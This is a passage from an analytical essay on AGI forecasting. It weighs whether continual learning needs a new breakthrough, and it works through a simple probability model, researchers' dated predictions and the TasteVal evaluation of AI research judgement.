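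His other ingredient is a steady supply of new units with random weights, which training then keeps or discards. Ordinary training starts with random weights and gradually uses up their variety, which makes later learning harder. Javed says developers would have to train a new model from scratch, rather than apply these methods to an existing one, so that it learned how to learn along with everything else. That would count as a new mechanism, but the two hope to have it working within a couple of years. They have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build it, so they stand to gain if others accept their account of the problem and their solution.

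Critics of current methods name different missing abilities. Ilya Sutskever said in a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which he called "a very fundamental thing". A model with this weakness could remember every correction and still apply each one too narrowly. Sutton says that, besides continual learning, AI lacks the ability to learn a model of the world, with concepts it has discovered for itself, and then plan with that model. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, proposed a design in 2022 that also centres on a learned model of the world.

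Dario Amodei sees much less need for anything new. In early 2026 he told Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that he still held his 2017 hypothesis, which he calls the "Big Blob of Compute". According to Mowshowitz, the hypothesis is that progress depends mainly on computation, the amount and quality of data, the length of training and an objective that scales. Mowshowitz also reports that Amodei places in-context learning somewhere between human short-term and long-term learning, and thinks the absence of human-style learners probably doesn't matter. Like other company leaders, Amodei has a stake in the answer but also sees unreleased models.

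The evidence on weight updates doesn't settle this disagreement. In the experiments with small models, updates mostly damaged old abilities or reduced the capacity to learn new ones, but large models suffer less from this interference, according to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*. The claim that more of the current training can't help would be wrong if a company used known methods to fine-tune a frontier model on its work every week for six months, and the model improved as much as a new employee would without getting worse at anything important. Less direct evidence against the claim would be that each new model needed fewer examples than the last to learn a job that no developer had trained for.

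### Required and sufficient

Continual learning might not be enough for AGI, even if AGI requires it. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI forecasts, argued this soon after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. In his view, pretraining gives models broad but shallow ability. Reinforcement learning gives them much stronger ability, enough for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but only in the narrow skills that developers build tasks for. AGI would need training as broad as pretraining and as strong as reinforcement learning. A model that remembered everything its users told it might be more useful at work but still be shallow outside the skills it had practised.

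Nesov makes an exception for a system that, whenever it meets a new skill, sets up its own practice tasks and trains on them without help, because this would supply the breadth that reinforcement learning lacks. Another possible source of breadth he mentions is to have a model reason before predicting each word of ordinary text and reward it for good predictions. This would cover every subject people write about but take an enormous amount of computation per word. One critic expects that using the computation to train a larger model in the usual way would work better.

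In June 2025, Patel wrote that an AI able to learn on the job might quickly become superintelligent without further improvements in algorithms, because its copies could pool what they learned from every job in the economy. But by December, he expected companies to make real progress on continual learning and then discover that AGI needed other things too. He compared continual learning with in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers are still improving.

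The two views are compatible if "continual learning" covers a wide range of abilities. An assistant that remembers an accountant's corrections and applies them sensibly to new invoices has a modest form. Byrnes's sealed geniuses, who build one new science on top of another, have a very strong form, and an AI that could do the same would probably be an AGI already.

Matching an office worker requires only the modest form, and long records and regular fine-tuning already provide some of that. The doubts about current methods are most convincing for the strong form, which few jobs require. A definition like Hassabis's, which includes a test of deriving general relativity, comes much closer to requiring it. An argument is therefore about two different abilities if it uses Patel's editors to show that AI needs continual learning and Byrnes's geniuses to show that current methods can't provide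 it.

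## How a required breakthrough changes a forecast

A forecaster who is unsure whether AGI needs a new mechanism can assign a probability to that and calculate how far it moves the forecast date. The calculation has four inputs: the probability p that AGI needs a new mechanism, the yearly rate r at which researchers would find it, the lag L between the discovery and a version that works at scale, and the probability G(t) that everything else AGI requires is ready within t years.

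### The calculation

Suppose a forecaster knew that developers would have the other abilities ready in four years, that researchers would find the missing method in two, and that making it work at scale would take one more. AGI would then arrive in four years, because the two kinds of work happen at the same time and the slower one takes four years. Adding the times together would give seven years, which is right only if nobody starts looking for the method until everything else is finished.

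Real dates are uncertain. With a constant rate of discovery, the chance that researchers have found the method within s years is 1 − exp(−rs). For AGI to arrive by year t, they must find it by year t − L. If discovery is independent of progress on the other abilities, then for any t later than L:

P(AGI within t years) = (1 − p) × G(t) + p × G(t) × (1 − exp(−r(t − L)))

The first term covers the case where AGI needs no breakthrough, and the second covers the case where it needs one and the breakthrough comes in time.

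These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them. Suppose there is a 60% chance (p) that AGI needs a breakthrough and a 60% chance that the other abilities will be ready within four years. A one-year lag after the discovery leaves researchers three years to make it. At a rate of 0.15 a year, they have a 36% chance of finding the method in that time. The chance of AGI within four years is then 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.36, or about 37%. At a rate of 0.5 a year, it is about 52%. If AGI needed no breakthrough, the chance would be 60%.

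The probability of needing a breakthrough, p, has only a moderate effect on the forecast. At the slower rate, raising p by ten percentage points lowers the chance of AGI within four years by about four points, and even if a breakthrough is certainly needed, the chance is still 22%. A lag of two years instead of one lowers the forecast from 37% to 33%. A lag of four years or more lowers it to 24%, because even a breakthrough found tomorrow would come too late to help.

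The example extends to later years if the other abilities are also assumed to arrive at a constant rate. A rate of about 0.23 a year gives the same 60% after four years.

| | Years until a 50% chance of AGI | Years until a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| AGI needs no breakthrough | 3.0 | 10.1 |
| 60% chance of needing one, discovery rate 0.5 | 3.8 | 10.3 |
| 60% chance of needing one, discovery rate 0.15 | 5.5 | 15.2 |

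Requiring a breakthrough hardly changes the forecast if the search for it goes fast. If the search goes slowly, the median date moves two and a half years later and the 90% date moves five years later.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because anything that speeds up AI research in general should make both the discovery and the other abilities arrive sooner. If the discovery arrived in time only in futures where the other abilities did too, the 37% would rise to 46%.

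### How often ideas of this size come along

The discovery rate is the hardest input to estimate. Scott Alexander tries to estimate it in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), a reply to people who think that AGI must be far off if language models can't become AGI. He lists the landmark discoveries behind today's models: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the network design behind language models) in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. He then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a wait that has lasted T years should last about T more.

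The transformer is nine years old, so he expects the next advance of that size in about nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an advance as big as deep learning, his estimate is sixteen years, with a 25% chance that it comes within about five. These figures fit the formula s/(T + s), which gives the chance of an advance within s years when the last comparable one was T years ago. With T = 9 and s = 3, the chance is 3/12, or 25%.

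The formula can replace the constant rate in the example. If the missing piece is as big as the transformer, the chance of finding it within three years is 25%, and the chance of AGI within four years is 33%. If it is only as big as the first reasoning models, which are two years old, those chances rise to 60% and 46%. Khoja and Hiscott expect a breakthrough of about the second size.

The answer also depends on the starting year. Researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting since 1989, and by the same rule a problem that has gone unsolved for 37 years has only a 7.5% chance of being solved in the next three. That puts the probability of AGI at 27%. Counting from 1989 seems too pessimistic, because for most of those years hardly anyone was working on the problem in systems like modern language models. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes a recent surge of interest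 in the subject, and Sutton and Javed have founded a company to work on it. Still, the rule doesn't determine which starting year is right, and the two extremes imply discovery rates that differ by more than a factor of ten.

Alexander thinks Lindy's Law overestimates the wait for a breakthrough. He says fields usually add enough researchers to keep the time between advances roughly constant, even if later ideas are harder to find, and AI has added researchers unusually fast.

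Alexander also argues that companies have had little reason to look for a breakthrough. Language models still get better as developers make them bigger, so betting on something else is risky. If scaling stopped working, he expects that companies would spend a few confused months trying out proposals they already had before progress resumed. Ryan Greenblatt made a similar point in his reply at Dwarkesh Podcast, where he guessed that developers hadn't tried more elaborate ways of learning from deployment because they had easier improvements to make first. If so, the lack of a breakthrough so far is only weak evidence that one is hard to find. But Alexander's estimate of a few months assumes that one of the existing proposals would work.

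### Whether the parts already exist

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that there is an overhang, meaning that the components of an advance exist but nobody has yet put them together, so progress could come suddenly. The essay says language models already have two kinds of superhuman memory, in the weights and in the context window, but no way to move information from one to the other. It suggests that Google's Titans and Hope designs could provide a way, and predicts that frontier models will use similar techniques before long.

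Its best evidence is an experiment in which Google researchers replaced some of the fixed blocks in Llama, an open model, with blocks that update at different speeds, then trained it further. The model then had to learn two little-documented languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, it lost the first language when it learned the second. With three levels of updating blocks, it retained the first almost as well as if it had never been taught the second.

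Google has kept working on this. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni published a post on 27 October 2026 about a method that gives a model a regular "sleep" phase. Between sleep phases, the model holds new information in fast, temporary memory. During sleep, it moves that information into new long-term weights to avoid overwriting older knowledge. It then trains on examples it generates by mixing different subjects. In tests on a series of unfamiliar languages, the model lost almost nothing it had learned earlier.

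Titans, Hope and the sleep method appeared over about two years, which looks more like steady research than a sudden combination of ready-made parts. When an investor asked Behrouz how far his results went towards continual learning, he doubted that they were enough. The same Transformer article quotes Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject and thinks Hope probably just makes a model forget a little less. Liu says researchers still choose and prepare everything such a model learns from, whereas a real learner would have to work out for itself what to learn from its experiences. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thinks the field is "three or four or five" big papers away.

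One reader of the overhang essay thinks the missing ingredient is data. Models learn from books and documents, which seldom show someone failing, getting feedback and doing better next time. The reader argues that Titans might already be capable of crude continual learning if someone trained it on many long records of this process. A company could buy such records, so on this view the delay depends on spending, not on a new idea. Someone replied that the data would come from deployment itself, and the two agreed that data for learning how to learn is scarce. Nobody seems to have published a test of one of these designs trained on a large collection of such records, which would settle the question.

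### When AI joins the search

All of these estimates use the past pace of research as a guide. In a June 2025 reply to Dwarkesh Patel, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a reason to expect faster progress. He thought that AI able to do all the coding would arrive in early 2028. Research on algorithms would then speed up, and it would speed up again once AI did all the research. He therefore expected learning methods that felt like they belonged to 2032 to arrive later in 2028.

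In the example, suppose the rate of discovery is 0.15 a year for two years and rises to 1.5 in the third. The chance of finding the method within three years then rises from 36% to 83%. The chance of AGI within four years rises from 37% to 54%, not far below the 60% if AGI needs no breakthrough. The requirement would then delay AGI by only a few months, provided that AI can do research without the missing ability. Patel doubted in 2025 that it could, but he has since largely changed his mind.

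The best measurement of AI's skill at choosing experiments is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), which tested research judgement separately from programming. The model being tested described experiments in words, and a second model, the same in every run, wrote the code and reported the results. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and the best human attempt set the standard.

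Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed about 17 hours to match the expert's progress in 40. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The new trend moved the AI Futures Model's median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. If the search for a learning method sped up by the same factor of 2.3, the rate in the example would rise from 0.15 to about 0.35, and the chance of AGI within four years would rise from 37% to 47%.

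That is probably too generous. The tasks are easy to score and give quick feedback, whereas a method for learning over months may look fine after 40 hours and fail in the third month. Models are getting to a good answer faster, but Jaffe and Sherburn found no acceleration in the quality of the models' final results, which doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The trend in quality may matter more for finding a mechanism nobody has thought of.

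TasteVal also leaves out the choice of problem, which matters a good deal in the search for a new way to learn. Anthropic's test of that kind of judgement uses 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and the model has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Other human researchers agree with those preferences about 77% of the time, so there is some shared judgement to measure, but it is much vaguer than a score on a programming task.

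Evidence from inside the companies suggests that the acceleration is real, whatever its size. Zvi reports in *AI #193* that Anthropic warned in its share offering filing that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. The warning is about AI progress as a whole, and faster progress overall doesn't guarantee a faster solution to one hard problem.

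### Predictions with dates

Several people have said when they expect continual learning, and one of their deadlines is about to pass.

Patel's prediction is the most precise. In June 2025, he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. His test was an AI video editor that after six months understood his preferences, his channel and his audience as well as a human editor would. He saw no obvious way to build this into current models, but noted that the first GPT model had come out only seven years earlier. Kokotajlo put the same ability at the end of 2028 and called this their only serious disagreement, since they roughly agreed about when AI would manage long computer tasks.

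If each of them assumed a constant yearly rate, Patel's would be about 0.1 and Kokotajlo's about 0.2. Their dates are for the finished ability, so they already include the lag. In the example, Patel's rate gives a 36% chance of AGI within four years and Kokotajlo's gives 44%. Their disagreement of more than three years about continual learning changes the chance of AGI by eight percentage points, because AGI may not need continual learning, and the other abilities may not be ready even if continual learning is.

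In December 2025, Patel forecast the stages more specifically. He expected companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning and that would count as progress. He thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years (Patel). That would put it between about 2031 and 2036.

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. With less than four weeks of the year left, there is no public sign that it has been solved. In August, *Coasean economics of agent swarms* described continual learning as entirely software around the model, which stores text files and puts them into the context window at the right moment, and criticized Claude's memory for often bringing up irrelevant material. Mint's October article on liability for self-changing AI says that developers still freeze a model's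 weights before releasing it. Google's sleep method is a research result that has not yet become a product. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) points out that the open model that edited its own weights in November did not build on its earlier gains.

Douglas might answer that a "satisfying" solution never had to change the weights. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicted that memory built from known methods would become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, and that forecast is holding up well. Astra's performance in unfamiliar games is impressive. But if a satisfying solution means that an assistant gets better at a job over several months, as Patel's editors did, Douglas's date was too early, unless Anthropic has a solution it hasn't shown.

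Demis Hassabis has changed his forecast for AGI more than anyone else in this group. In December 2025 he said it could be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide. He repeated that range in January in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), and said that, if pushed, he would guess that scaling existing ideas would not be enough. By February he was saying five to eight years, and still listed continual learning among the missing abilities, according to *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO* (Sharma).

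In April he was more hopeful. He put AGI at about 2030 in an interview transcribed in StationLM's *How to Build the Future* (2026). He said AGI would require continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory and more consistent performance, all still unsolved. But he now gave only even odds that one or two big new ideas would be needed. In May he gave a timeline of four years or less, citing growing confidence that the industry was on the right technical path (Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026)). Later in 2026 he shortened his estimate to two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

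Hassabis moved his date earlier by years, and his lower odds of needing a breakthrough explain little of that change. In the example, cutting p from 60% to 50% adds about four percentage points to the chance of AGI within four years. He must also have come to expect the other abilities sooner, or the missing ideas, or both. The article that gives his latest date takes its list of missing abilities from the April interview, so it is unclear whether he still thinks all of them are unsolved. If he does, his forecast now requires solutions to continual learning and memory by 2029 at the latest, with time left to build them into a working system.

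### Why the late tail is long

Christian Henning argues in *Continual Learning* that nobody can forecast an ability with no trend to extend, so he would reject every date in this group. Forecasters do put probabilities on events without trends, such as large earthquakes, but they can usually base them on past cases. Here there are few cases and no agreement on which are comparable, so Henning is right to object to confident dates.

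A forecast can account for uncertainty about the discovery rate. Suppose a forecaster thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.5 a year. If three years pass without a discovery, the probability of the lower rate rises from 50% to 79%, because three years without a discovery are more likely if the problem is hard. The average rate falls from about 0.28 to 0.14. The forecaster's estimate of the chance of success in the next year therefore falls with each year that passes without a discovery, even though the problem has not become harder.

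Patel expects the yearly chance of AGI to decline for a different reason. In June 2025, he summed up his forecast as "this decade or bust", though he added that "bust" only meant a lower chance per year. Computing power for training the largest models had been growing more than fourfold a year, or about a thousandfold over five years. He argued that limits on chips, electricity and the share of the world economy that companies can spend on training would all prevent this growth from continuing past 2030. After that, progress would have to come mostly from better algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easy ones.

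A constant discovery rate doesn't account for a slowdown in the growth of computing. If the rate were 0.15 a year until the end of 2030 and 0.05 afterward, the chance of finding the method by the end of 2040 would be 67%, compared with 88% at a steady 0.15. Patel concluded that a world without AGI in 2030 might look fairly normal well into the 2030s or even the 2040s. This reasoning could fail if AI researchers kept improving algorithms after the growth in computing slowed.

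A forecaster can also put too much probability on late dates by multiplying the chances of several breakthroughs as if they were independent. The four items on Hassabis's April list are continual learning, long-term reasoning, memory and consistency. If each has a 60% chance of being solved within some period, multiplying gives only a 13% chance of solving all four. But if AI research is equally likely to go fast or slowly, and each item has a 95% chance in the fast case and a 25% chance in the slow one, each still has a 60% chance overall, while the chance of solving all four is 41%.

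The four abilities may also overlap. A method that let a model learn from months of work would presumably improve its memory too, and might well make it more consistent. Treating one difficulty as four separate abilities makes AGI look less likely without adding any evidence.

### From a discovery to AGI

The lag could be anything from months to several years. ChatGPT, the first big commercial success built on the transformer, came five years after the transformer was invented. Alexander says developers spent most of that time scaling up, and a company that found a new method in 2030 could give it enormous computing power at once. Patel's example from 2025 suggests a longer lag. Training a model to reason by rewarding correct answers seems simple in hindsight, yet OpenAI took about two years to get from GPT-4 to its first reasoning model, despite having plenty of computing power.

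Once a method worked, models might learn very fast because, as Patel expected in 2025, their copies could pool what they learned. A person who becomes a good tax accountant can't copy that skill into a colleague's head. Models could learn from the work they already do for users. In June 2026 Patel estimated that 30 to 50% of an AI company's computing goes into running models for users, and at present almost none of that work improves the model (Dwarkesh Podcast).

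Greenblatt roughly estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations in a lifetime. In June 2025, he expected companies to soon use 10²⁷ for a single training run, about 3,300 times as many. If a new method learned as well from each experience as the best people do, and used about as much computation as a brain does, one such run would be worth roughly 3,300 human lifetimes of learning. Greenblatt thinks this would produce vastly superhuman AI almost immediately.

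He cautiously concludes from the comparison that either AI will go on learning less from each experience than people do, or learning as well as people will take far more computation than a brain uses. If the method needed 3,300 times as much, the computation in the same training run would cover only one human lifetime of learning. Companies would then have to wait years for cheaper chips or a more efficient version.

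In his December 2025 essay, Patel himself doubted how much AI copies would keep gaining by sharing what they learn. He expected the first thousand copies of an AI consultant to learn a great deal from their work, the next thousand to learn less, and the millionth to seldom see anything important that the others had missed. If each tenfold increase in copies cut mistakes by a fifth, for example, going from a thousand copies to a million would only roughly halve them. He also expected the first version to be weak and competitors to copy it soon, so he no longer thought the first company to make it work would pull far ahead.

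Sharing also can't supply what an AI can learn only at one workplace, such as how a particular supplier quotes its prices. Some of the lag is the time that trials take. The first real trial of an AI that is supposed to get better at a job over six months takes six months, and a developer who finds a fault at the end has to run the trial again.
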